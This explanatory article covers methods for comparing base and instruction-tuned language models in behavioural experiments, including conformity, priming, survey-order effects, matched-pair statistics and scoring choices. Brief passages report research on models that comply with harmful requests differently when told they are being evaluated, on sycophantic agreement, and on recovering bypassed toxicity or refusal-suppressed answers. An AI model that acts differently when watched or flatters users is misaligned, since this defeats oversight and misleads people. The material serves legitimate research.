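# Absent or suppressed? Comparing base and instruction-tuned language models in behavioural experiments

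## What a missing effect in a tuned model can mean

Researchers often run psychology experiments on language models and compare the models' answers with people's. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment of the 1950s, participants said which of three lines matched a reference line after several confederates had all named the same wrong one. About a third of participants went along with the group. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave a text version to three openly available chat models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Five scripted group members wrote the same wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model's turn. When the prompt presented this as a routine group task, none of the three models followed the group in any of 120 trials.

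All three models had gone through long training meant to make them accurate and helpful. That training may have removed an earlier tendency to conform, or only kept it out of the answers, so the zero effect does not show that language models in general do not conform. Both cases would produce the same result, and the main way to tell them apart is to test the base models, as they were before they were trained to be assistants.

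### From text predictor to assistant

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining adjusts the model on a very large body of text to give a high probability to the token that actually came next. Formally, it maximises the sum of log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over all positions t, where x_t is the token at position t. A model with only this training is a *base model*. Given a question, it produces a likely continuation of the text. That may be the right answer, but *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) points out that it may equally be a wrong answer followed by an explanation of why it is wrong, since textbooks contain those too.

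*Post-training* is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant. It usually has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, using the same objective as before but summing only over the response tokens. Preference optimisation, commonly done with direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of a better and a worse response to the same instruction and widens the gap between the log-probabilities the model gives them. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a second model trained to predict human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or from a fixed rule that checks the answer, which is how *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the newer variant with "verifiable rewards". Here,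 a *tuned model* is any model that has been through post-training, whether its developer calls it "instruct", "chat" or "aligned".

Post-training is much shorter than base training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their base versions were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained in two much shorter rounds, one on selected data and one on long documents. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning followed. For the larger model, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The institute released saved copies of the models, or *checkpoints*, from all these stages. Many developers release less. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, which is similar in size to the larger Olmo 3 model, has no public base model.

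Post-training also changes the format of the input. A tuned model receives a conversation as one long string of tokens, with special markers showing where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end. A *chat template* specifies where these markers go. Developers choose their own templates, and Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* shows two models that use different markers even though they were made from the same base model. Tuned models still work by continuing a sequence of tokens, so if the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, a tuned model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. A base model has no template and receives the same text in *plain format*, as a passage to be continued.

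A behavioural experiment on a base or instruction-tuned model compares its answers to two versions of the same items, a neutral control and a treatment that adds something that sways people. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) built 739 such pairs from Pew Research Center survey questions, and added 1,839 more in which the only change was typos or scrambled letters, which do not sway people. One control item asks how important having children is for a woman to live a fulfilling life, with options running from "essential" to "not important". The treatment version reverses the options, because people tend to favour those at the top. The researchers drew 50 answers per question from each model, computed the shift between the two versions and averaged it over all pairs of the same kind. From here on, *effect* means this difference in behaviour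 between treatment and control, and a *null result* is a measured effect that cannot be distinguished from zero.

### What could lie behind the zero

The simplest explanation is *absence*, meaning that the model has no tendency that would produce the effect. For example, if training never made the model lean towards the majority's answer, the treatment has no such leaning to trigger. A good candidate for absence is the sunk-cost effect, people's habit of continuing a failing project because they have already paid for it. Bose found a difference of exactly zero in nine of twelve versions of that experiment on gpt-oss-120B, and of at most 0.019 in the rest, against about 0.35 in people. Naming the experiment, inventing new projects and giving the model a personality all failed to produce the effect. But the experiment tested only a tuned model, so it cannot show whether the tendency was missing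 before tuning.

*Erasure* means that the base model had the tendency and post-training removed it. For example, a model that used to follow the majority might learn from thousands of worked examples to compare only the lines. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, lean towards this reading. They measured how well models predict the individual responses of about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments, and tuned models did worse than their own base models in almost every comparison. The gap was among the largest in reasoning tasks, where Binz, Akata and colleagues suggest that base models may capture human heuristics which post-training then overwrites. This mechanism is a guess, because their measure is based only on the probabilities a model assigns to responses, and the score would fall whether the heuristic was gone or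 was still there but no longer affected the response.

With *suppression*, the tendency survives in the tuned model, but post-training keeps it out of the answers. A model might still lean towards the group's answer internally but override it or decline to answer. The best-developed case concerns opinions. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Where a model refused, they measured the probabilities it gave to the permitted answers at the first token of the refusal. On the 29 most sensitive questions, these hidden distributions matched the human survey data slightly better than the answers models gave freely (0.718 against 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match), but the difference in means did not hold across a broader set of 222 sensitive questions. They found more persuasive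 evidence when they removed the internal signal that drives refusal, and the model gave the answer it had already encoded.

An older result is similar. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make the small model GPT-2 medium less toxic. They found that the capabilities behind the toxic text were "not removed, but rather bypassed", and that a simple change brought the toxicity back. In principle, suppression differs from erasure in that a suppressed tendency can be recovered from the tuned model. In practice the distinction is less clear, because a failure to recover a tendency may only mean that nobody tried hard enough.

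A missing effect can also come from the measurement. If a model is nearly certain of its answer in both versions of a problem, an effect may exist but not show up in its choices. Bose tested gpt-oss-120B on a framing problem in which people prefer a sure outcome when the text describes gains and a gamble when it describes losses. The model took the sure option almost every time under both wordings, so the difference was only 0.02. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger effect for a different problem and several model families, with a logically equivalent rewording moving choices by 64.5 percentage points.

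Refusals can also hide an effect. When Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between its own group and another, the model refused in 10 to 24% of trials unless the prompt gave it a personality. The refusal rate also differed between the conditions being compared. Bose's software at first recorded these refusals as unreadable output because they contained curly apostrophes and it looked for straight ones. Sometimes there is too little data to detect an effect. Zero conforming answers in 120 trials are still compatible with a true rate of up to 3.1%. Sampling the same question more times may not help much, because the answers can be nearly identical. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 questions from Qwen3-14B. All ten were near-copies of one another for 28.5% of questions in the tuned model, compared with 1% in the base model.

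The choice of items matters just as much. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) had six recent commercial models fill a blank in a sentence, first alone and then after reading the unanimous answers of other "participants". When ten participants all gave a word that the model had sometimes written when working alone, the model's choice of that word rose by 49 points on average. When they gave a word far in meaning from the model's own, its choice of that word did not rise. An obviously wrong line is much more like the second kind of word than the first. Bose's zero result may therefore be weak evidence of what the same three models do when the majority's answer is plausible.

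Finally, the model may not be doing the task. A tuned model that gets the wrong markers and rambles in the user's voice will do so in both conditions, so the difference between them will be zero. In the Asch task, a model that ignored the transcript would name the right line every time, just as a model that read the transcript and resisted the group would. Bose's other conditions make this unlikely for the two larger models, since both often followed the group under some prompts. It is less clear for Llama 3.1 8B, whose conformity rate never went above 10% in the line task. Base models are more likely than tuned ones to ignore a task.

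### What hangs on the difference

If the tendency is only suppressed, the null result holds only for the prompts tested. Naming the Asch experiment in the prompt raised gpt-oss-120B's conformity from 0% to 83%. Llama 3.3 70B stayed near zero until the prompt also described it as warm and cooperative, which raised its conformity to 46%. Neither increase proves that the model already had a tendency to conform. The experiment's name indicates how participants are supposed to behave, and the Llama figure fell to under 4% when invented strings of symbols replaced the lines, which looks more like recall of a famous study. Still, anyone who had relied on the original results, for instance when letting several models deliberate together, would have been wrong about what these models do under a slightly different prompt. Zahraei and colleagues likewise found that asking a model how an average citizen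 of a country would respond revealed part of what was suppressed when they asked it directly.

Further training can do the same. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether models' answers use what they represent internally, by having models judge whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgments to otherwise identical fine-tuning data improved the answers on newspaper and textbook material, with little change in how the models represented the texts. On chat messages, the same addition made the models tend to label human texts as AI and AI texts as human. So a modest amount of new data can change how a model turns what it represents into an answer, whereas an absent tendency would have to be taught from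 scratch. This matters in practice because companies often fine-tune released models on their own data.

A missing effect may also be specific to one firm's post-training, even when it is reported as a general claim such as "language models show no conformity". *The Alignment Veto* found no reliable relation between a model's size and its extra refusals on sensitive questions, but within the Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 families those extra refusals increased with each stage of post-training. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared the Olmo 3 7B base model with its tuned version on prompts that announced either a safety evaluation or a real deployment. The base model complied with harmful requests somewhat more often under the evaluation wording, while the tuned model complied less often. Slightly weaker post-training could have produced a model that showed no difference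 between the two wordings, only because of how strongly it happened to be tuned.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) offers contrary evidence. It swapped instruction datasets between base models and found that cognitive biases mostly followed the base model, with the tuning data playing a much smaller part. If that were generally true, a missing effect in a tuned model would usually originate in pretraining. However, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites one study in which GPT models before ChatGPT showed intuitive biases that weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, and another in which tuning introduced biases that the base model lacked. Because the evidence is mixed, no general presumption can settle whether a particular missing effect comes from pretraining or tuning.

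### Running the experiment on the base model

Running the same experiment on the base model from which the developer made the tuned one can help settle the question. The two models together are a *matched pair*. Tjuatja and colleagues had several such pairs in their survey study, all from Meta's Llama 2 family. Reversing the answer options shifted the responses of the 70B base model by 5.1 in the human direction (p < 0.001). In its chat version the shift was −0.5, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.745). Someone who tested only the chat model could have concluded that models of this kind have no preference for options at the top of a list, but the base model does have one. In the two smaller pairs the shift changed direction, from 24.9 to −9.8 and from 45.8 to −9.3, which suggests that tuning does not simply switch the effect off.

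The comparison can also show that post-training did not cause a deficit. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that tuned models were poor at listing all the acceptable answers to a problem, and considered whether post-training, which rewards short, decisive replies, had taught them to stop early. The base model had the same deficit when given the identical plain-text prompt with three worked examples. It named wrong candidates rather than holding back right ones, so tuning had not created the problem.

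If the base model shows an effect and the tuned model doesn't, that is evidence against the effect having been absent from the start. Tuning may have erased the effect or suppressed it, and only further tests on the tuned model can distinguish the two. This inference requires that the base model is doing the task, is the model the tuned one was actually trained from, and has had no assistant training itself. The prompt format must also not account for the difference, and the measure must be able to detect a shift in both models.

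## The matched experiment and how to read its outcomes

A matched comparison keeps everything except the model the same. A convenient example is the false-belief task, a standard psychological test of whether people keep track of what someone else knows. In one passage, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta then moves it to the fridge. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and a reader who has followed the story would add "garage". In the control version, David is there when Marta moves the wine, so the right word is "fridge". In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave passages of this kind to 41 openly available models, 21 of them tuned.

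### Setting up the comparison

A researcher first needs a base model and its instruction-tuned version, but some developers release only the tuned version, as Microsoft did with Phi-4. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares base and tuned models from several families but has no base model to compare with Phi-4, which it attributes to safety concerns.

Both models then receive the same items, each in a treatment and a control version. Trott and colleagues wrote 12 scenarios in 16 versions each, for a total of 192 passages. Besides changing what the character knew, they varied which location the passage mentioned first, which it mentioned last, and whether the final sentence used "thinks" or "looks for". Because these features are balanced, a model's bias toward the last location mentioned affects treatment and control equally and cancels out when the two are compared.

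Sometimes researchers have to drop items, for instance because a model cannot answer even the control version. If they do this separately for each model, they end up comparing the models on different items. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a study of how the components of a network respond when researchers disable some of them, avoids this by using only items that both the base and tuned models had answered correctly. Its conclusion therefore covers only items that are easy enough for both.

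The scored answers must match too. For both base and tuned models, Trott and colleagues subtracted the log-probability of one location word as the next word from that of the other. This gives the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. They deliberately gave both kinds of model the same plain passage to continue. That could put tuned models at a disadvantage, since post-training mostly consists of answering requests inside a chat template, so they also tested the 21 tuned models with their own templates and a direct question. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, though the best single score still came from a plain passage.

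Prompts can matter much more than that. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared pairs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the base models consistently did better, and for Llama 3 70B the drop from base to tuned was 32.67%. The tuned models matched or beat the base models only when the prompt included examples. A researcher who tried both prompts but reported only one could therefore have published either conclusion.

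The researcher should fix the analysis before seeing any results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that choices multiply across the prompt, model, decoding settings, retries, answer-parsing rules, and metric. Two reasonable options for each of these six already give 64 versions of the experiment. A plan for a matched comparison should also name the pairs, the rule for excluding items, and the test that will decide whether the two models differ.

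### The difference between the two effects

For each item i, subtract the model's score in the control version from its score in the treatment version. Call the result e_base,i for the base model and e_tuned,i for the tuned one. Each model's effect is the average over all n items:

E_base = (1/n) Σ e_base,i

E_tuned = (1/n) Σ e_tuned,i

The quantity of interest is D = E_base − E_tuned. If positive values of E represent effects in the human direction, a positive D means that the base model shows more of the effect. Statisticians call this an interaction between the treatment and the type of model. *Venn Diagrams May Indicate Erroneous Statistical Reasoning in Transcriptomics* calls it a "difference of differences".

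Researchers often test each model separately without estimating D. Suppose the base model's effect is 0.25 and the tuned model's is 0.10, each with a standard error of 0.10. The base effect is 2.5 standard errors from zero (p = 0.012), and the tuned effect is one (p = 0.32). D is 0.15, and if the two estimates are independent, its standard error is √(0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.14. D is therefore about 1.1 standard errors from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.43. These results are compatible with post-training having changed nothing, so the separate tests don't show that the tuned model lacks the effect or that post-training removed it.

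The numbers, divided by 100 here, are from *the difference*, a short post by Gelman (2005) about how common this mistake is in applied research. The mistake has remained common. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* examined 200 articles whose titles claimed a sex difference. In 111 of them, the researchers had tested females and males separately and treated a difference in p-values as a sex difference.

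The standard error of 0.14 assumes independence, but the two models answered the same items. If some items pull strongly on both models and others on neither, then a lucky or unlucky choice of items moves both estimates together, and much of that error disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for comparing two models' scores, which applies equally to their effects:

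SE(D) = √(SE_base² + SE_tuned² − 2r · SE_base · SE_tuned)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' effects across items. In the example, r = 0.5 reduces the standard error to 0.10, and D is still not significant. With r = 0.75 the standard error falls to 0.07, and the same D of 0.15 becomes significant (p = 0.03). In practice, you can compute e_base,i − e_tuned,i for every item and take the standard error of those differences, without calculating r.

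Miller expects positive correlations between models' scores, because even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions. But subtracting control from treatment removes much of what makes an item hard or easy, so the correlation between effects may be much weaker. It can be negative if post-training reverses the effect most strongly on the items where it used to be largest, and the standard error is then larger than if the effects were independent.

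Items are also not always independent. The 16 versions of one false-belief scenario share their characters and objects, so 192 passages carry less information than 192 separate stories would. Miller shows how to compute standard errors by group, and on one reading-comprehension test they were three times as large as the naive ones. Repeated answers to one item are not independent either, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns against counting each as a new participant. More answers per item reduce the noise from sampling answers but not the noise from the choice of questions, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) treats separately.

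When a study covers several pairs, each additional test is another chance of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared all six possible pairings at the 5% level. At least one comparison was significant in 19% of runs. His remedy is to fit a single statistical model to all the data, with a term for each question, and then make corrected comparisons. The question term is easy to leave out. In his first attempt on real data, he included only the subject area, and the standard error of a comparison between two models was 0.0157 instead of 0.0130 because the analysis did not account for both models having answered the same questions.

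### What each outcome supports

The effect in each model and the test of D together give five main outcomes. In the table, "no effect" means there is good evidence that the effect is close to zero, which requires an equivalence test, not just a large p-value.

| Base model | Tuned model | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | No effect | Post-training changed the behaviour, provided D is clearly different from zero | Whether the tendency is erased or suppressed |
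| No effect | No effect | Post-training probably did not cause the null result | Whether the tendency is absent, or the task or measure failed to bring it out |
| Effect | Effect | The tendency predates post-training and still reaches the answers | Whether post-training made it weaker or stronger, which depends on D |
| No effect | Effect | Post-training created the effect or made it visible | Whether the base model had the tendency but was not doing the task |
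| Effect | Opposite effect | Post-training did more than switch the effect off | Whether the old tendency survives underneath a new one |

The Llama 2 70B pair in the survey study by Tjuatja and colleagues looks like the outcome in the first row, with an effect of 5.1 in the base model and −0.5 in the chat model. The published p-values imply a standard error of roughly 1.5 for the chat model and no more than that for the base model. The difference between the effects, D, is therefore 5.6 with a standard error of at most about 2.2, which is significant even without accounting for the items the two models share.

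A null result in both the base and the instruction-tuned model is weaker evidence that both lack an ability than it may seem, because a small effect could easily go undetected in both. After correcting for 41 tests, Trott and colleagues found that only 14 of their models responded reliably to what the character knew. The other 27 may still have this sensitivity, because each test used just 12 scenarios and had to meet a strict threshold. The average effect was clear when they analysed all the models together, and all seven of the larger models they tested separately showed it.

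*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a case where both models have the effect. It looks for the attention heads (components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) that make a model agree with a user's stated opinion. The base model already had such heads. The tuned model's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Since D is negative here, post-training seems to have amplified an effect that came from pretraining. The base model received plain text and the tuned model a chat template, but the study also ran the tuned model with the base model's phrasing, which rules out at least the wording as an explanation for the difference.

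An effect that appears only in the tuned model is harder to interpret. Post-training may have taught the model a new bias, or it may have taught the model to follow the instructions, allowing a bias from pretraining to show for the first time. In a reversal, such as those in the two smaller Llama 2 pairs, D is large even though the tuned model's effect is not zero. An average effect near zero in a tuned model can come from a reversal on half the items and the original effect on the rest, so it helps to check individual items before calling the effect null.

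### A worked case: repetition priming

People classify a word faster and more accurately if they have recently seen it, an effect psychologists call repetition priming. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, looked for it in 15 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters: seven matched pairs and Phi-4. The models had to label 182 nouns, such as "tiger" and "bus", as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words (the lag) between one appearance and the next. Earlier words and the labels given to them stayed in the prompt, which grew into a long list of completed trials.

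At each appearance, Ren and Wang computed a log-probability margin:

margin = log P(correct label) − log P(incorrect label)

Priming is the margin at a later appearance minus the margin at the first one, so the first appearance serves as the control. By the fourth appearance, priming in the seven base models was between +5.04 and +6.89. Even the smallest of these increases multiplies the odds of the correct label by about 150. Priming varied much more among the tuned models, from +3.80 in Phi-4 to negative values in two models, where the repetitions made the correct label less likely.

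| Pair | Base: final priming | Tuned: final priming | D | Base: change per unit of lag | Tuned: change per unit of lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | +5.18 | +3.78 | 1.40 | +0.02 | −0.09 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +5.04 | +3.21 | 1.83 | −0.04 | −0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | +5.59 | +3.31 | 2.28 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +5.52 | +2.31 | 3.21 | −0.03 | −0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | +6.89 | +2.05 | 4.84 | −0.03 | −0.30 |
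| Mistral 7B | +5.34 | −1.63 | 6.97 | −0.01 | −0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +5.32 | −4.14 | 9.46 | −0.01 | −0.21 |

D is positive in all seven pairs. Treating each pair as one observation gives an average of 4.3 with a standard error of 1.1, so the conclusion does not depend on comparing p-values. In the outcome table's categories, five pairs have the effect in both models but weaker after tuning, and two have a reversal. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, D grows with every increase in model size.

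The same data could lead a reader to make this mistake. Ren and Wang also estimated how much each model's margin rose per appearance. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the slope was 1.62 and highly significant in the base model, but 0.88 and not significant in the tuned model. The slopes differ by 0.74, with a standard error of 0.53 if we calculate it from the published t-values and assume the estimates are independent. That difference is too small, relative to its standard error, to show that the slopes differ in this pair. Ren and Wang avoid the mistake by basing their claims on the pattern across families rather than on single models' p-values.

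Their main finding is that lag, the number of intervening words, affected the margin differently in base and tuned models. None of the base models' margins changed significantly with lag. In the tuned models the margin fell as lag grew, significantly so in five of the eight after correction for multiple tests. In an analysis of all the models together, the interaction between model type and lag was −0.26 (standard error 0.04), meaning each additional intervening word lowered the tuned models' margin by 0.26 more than the base models'.

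That standard error is probably too small. The analysis allowed overall margins to differ between models and between words, but assumed that all models of one type respond to lag in the same way. *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* (Barr, 2013) recommends letting such responses vary too, which here means a separate lag slope for each model. The slopes in the table vary, from −0.09 to −0.34 among the tuned models. The difference in slope within each pair averages −0.18, with a standard error of 0.03, and is negative in all seven pairs. The interaction therefore holds under a stricter test, although it appears smaller. However, four of the seven pairs come from the same developer and model family.

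In a second experiment, the models completed sentences that left the last word open, such as "James had to see his doctor about his", after seeing the target word in other sentences. The base models again showed more priming (+2.11 to +4.12, against +0.61 to +1.85 for the tuned models), and only the tuned models' priming fell with lag. But this time no tuned model reversed, so the two reversals, in Mistral and the largest Qwen model, are specific to the labelling task.

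Ren and Wang also ran the labelling task on 40 people, using ten of the words. Average response times dropped from 648 to 539 milliseconds between the first and fourth appearance of a word. The benefit of repetition shrank with lag, as in the tuned models, but repetition never slowed people down, which resembles the base models. Milliseconds and log-probabilities have no common scale, so only the shapes of these patterns are comparable.

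### What the priming study can attribute to post-training

Ren and Wang conclude that base models process repeated words automatically and that tuned models re-evaluate them in context. In the first of two supporting tests, they replaced the earlier labels in the prompt with dots but kept the words. Average priming in the base models fell to +0.70, about 15% of its former level, and was clearly negative in seven of the eight tuned models. They interpret the remaining +0.70 as a response to the word itself. By the same reasoning, most of the original effect depended on the labels, and a model can do well on the fourth "tiger" by copying the label from the third. The largest Qwen model fits their account poorly, since its average priming was less negative without the labels (−0.61) than with them (−2.84).

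The other test disabled attention heads. For the Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B pairs, Ren and Wang picked the ten heads whose attention to earlier appearances of a word best predicted priming. Switching these off cut priming in the Llama base model from 6.89 to 2.62, while switching off ten random heads left it at 6.12. In the tuned Llama model, switching off the targeted heads made almost no difference (2.05 to 1.97). The Qwen pair showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the base models retrieve and use earlier appearances of a word. It is less informative about the tuned models because attention to earlier appearances hardly predicted their priming, so the ten heads picked for them may have been close to an arbitrary choice.

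The greater difficulty is that only the tuned models received chat templates. Ren and Wang checked for prompt effects by running the Llama 3 pair with three versions of the instructions, and the lag slopes hardly changed, ranging from −0.04 to +0.01 for the base model and from −0.32 to −0.27 for the tuned one. But the versions differed only in wording, such as "Label:" in place of "Answer:", and the tuned model had its chat template every time. Separating the effect of the template from that of the training would require running the base models with the template or the tuned models without it, and Ren and Wang report neither. Their D therefore measures the combined effect of post-training and the chat template. Trott and colleagues saw a small gain from templates, which suggests that the template's share could be modest, but they measured accuracy on a different task.

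The control condition also has a weakness. Ren and Wang cleared the prompt before each word's first appearance, so no completed trials preceded it. By the fourth appearance, the prompt contained between 6 and 48 completed trials. A base model can learn from these examples what the task is, while a tuned model may already have understood it from the instructions. Some of the base models' apparent priming, and some of D, may therefore be a practice effect.

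A further experiment indicates the size of this problem. They taught the Llama 3 base model to sort 20 words under the arbitrary labels A and B, then swapped the labels and tested it on those words and on new ones. The margin was 5.02 for the familiar words and 4.02 for the new ones, compared with 0.98 at the very first appearance, so only 1.00 of the increase came from having seen the particular word. Arbitrary labels leave more to learn than "living" and "nonliving", so practice probably matters less in the main experiment. If practice alone explained the gains, they should also be larger at longer lags, where more examples come before each repetition, unless learning levels off after a handful of trials. The base models showed no such increase.

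*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* advises treating conclusions as tentative when a design cannot separate the effect of an intervention from the effect of time. Here, separating them would take little extra work. The words between repetitions appear as deep in the prompt as the repeated words, so their margins would show how much a model improves even on words it has not seen before.

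Even if post-training produced all of D, this would not show whether the tendency was removed or suppressed. Ren and Wang suggest that tuned models still retrieve earlier appearances but "filter" or "gate" them before they reach the answer, which would be suppression. The head experiment cannot confirm this, because disabling heads would have just as little effect if post-training had cut the connection. Ren and Wang leave open whether the change comes from a way of resolving conflicts between old and new information or from a general habit of avoiding repetition that the models picked up in post-training. They note that separating the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation would require checkpoints from between the two stages.

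## Measuring the effect and showing that a null is a null

Ren and Wang measured priming as a change in log-probabilities. If they had only counted correct labels, a model that labelled every word correctly the first time would have shown no priming, however much repetition raised the probability of those labels. So a null result depends on the measure as well as on the model. Even with a good measure, failing to find an effect doesn't show that any effect is too small to matter, which takes a different kind of test.

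### Five ways to score an answer

Take the false-belief passage that ends with "David thinks the wine is in the". A researcher could score the model's answer in any of these ways:

| Measure | In the David passage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled choices | Draw 100 answers and count "garage" | Small shifts, which get lost in sampling noise |
| Most likely answer | Note which of the two words is more probable | Any shift that leaves the same word ahead |
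| Answer probability | P("garage") | Shifts in a model that is nearly certain |
| Log-odds | log P("garage") − log P("fridge") | Whether the model would write either word |
| Judged free text | Let the model reply freely and have a person or another model classify the reply | Changes in confidence, and whatever the judge misreads |

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) shows how much sampling can miss. Ansari asked 15 matched pairs of base and tuned models for a random whole number between 1 and N and computed the probability of every possible answer. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens by the probability that the model stops there, because otherwise every 17 would also count as a 1. Base models gave 1 and N 0.30 to 0.60 times as often as the average number in between, and tuned models almost never gave them. Earlier studies typically drew about 100 answers per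 setting, which is too few to tell these rates apart, since even a uniform choice from 1 to 100 would produce an end number only twice in 100 draws on average.

Samples also reflect both the model's own preferences and the decoding settings. In Ansari's data, most of the unevenness came from the model, but that may not be true elsewhere. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) found that sampling at low temperature, which favours the most likely tokens, left almost no variation in the answers and led to overestimated effect sizes.

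Recording only the most likely answer loses even more. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) tested whether models separate two numbers more sharply when one has more digits than the other. The Llama 3 8B base model's choices reflected only the position of the options. But the size of its preference depended on whether the two numbers had the same number of digits, and this effect (d = 0.55, in standard-deviation units) was the largest of the six models. An analysis of its choices alone would have given a null result.

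A judge has to classify free-text replies, and its errors shrink the measured effect. If it misclassifies 10% of replies in both conditions, a true difference of 0.30 is measured as 0.24. Base models often write messier text that is harder to classify, so their measured effect may shrink more than the tuned model's. Studies of sycophancy also count how often a model gives up its answer when challenged, and this measure has other problems.

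### Reading probabilities or asking a question

Some tendencies can be measured without asking the model anything. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, give the example of a sentence beginning "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word, or quote the fragment and ask the model which word is likely to come next. Asking requires the model to report its grammatical knowledge as well as have it.

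Hu and Levy compared asking models questions with measuring their probabilities directly, using four tasks and six models. Direct probabilities nearly always gave better performance. The less a question resembled ordinary next-word prediction, the more weakly its results correlated with the direct ones. Hu and Levy conclude that a failure on such questions is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

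*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) repeated the comparison with 21 open models, base and tuned. On pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, direct probabilities and questions were both accurate, but they agreed only weakly (κ of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better with direct probabilities, and larger ones did better with questions.

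Post-training improves a model's ability to answer questions, so in a matched comparison a base model may appear to lack a tendency that it would show in ordinary text. The wording of a question can also hide what a tuned model is able to do. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* describes a test in which GPT-4 had to recognise a social blunder. It failed when asked whether the speaker knew the relevant fact, but passed when asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't. GPT-4 had reasoned soundly in the first case too, but did not commit to an answer without near-certainty.

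Many effects have no direct version, however. For example, a model conforms to a group when it answers a question, so the researcher has to ask one and then decide how to score the answer.

### When the scored token is not the answer

A common shortcut is to take the option letter with the highest probability as the first token of the reply. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared this letter with what six tuned models wrote in response to survey questions. For Llama 2 7B chat, the two differed in up to 66.2% of cases, partly because the model often refused or opened with a phrase such as "Sure". The highest rate of disagreement for the 70B version was much lower when the prompt contained no example answer. With an example ending in "Answer: C", the 70B version's first token favoured C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

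Scoring by the first token could partly explain the apparent reversals in the survey study by Tjuatja and colleagues. Wang and colleagues list that study among those that rely on the first token, and the reversals occurred in the two smaller Llama 2 pairs. On a knowledge test, the chat models in those pairs were also the Llama 2 chat models whose first tokens matched their written answers least often.

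Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, report an extreme case. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, allowing five numbers as answers. Three Qwen3 models began by answering the quoted question instead. In one example, the five numbers had a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion, but rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 produced an ordinary-looking forecast. Averaged over the three models, these forecasts scored 0.49 at predicting which questions the reader would get right, where 0.5 is chance. When Guo and colleagues started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the score rose to 0.62.

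A tiny answer mass (the total probability of the permitted answers) is a warning about the score, but the score may still contain information that doesn't appear in the written answer. In another test by Guo and colleagues, the words "True" and "False" were almost as improbable, yet their relative probabilities still predicted whether the model's answers were correct.

Scoring only the first token is not enough for longer answers. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) scores the complete strings "(A)" and "(B)", which are two or three tokens long depending on the model. It also averages over both orders of the options.

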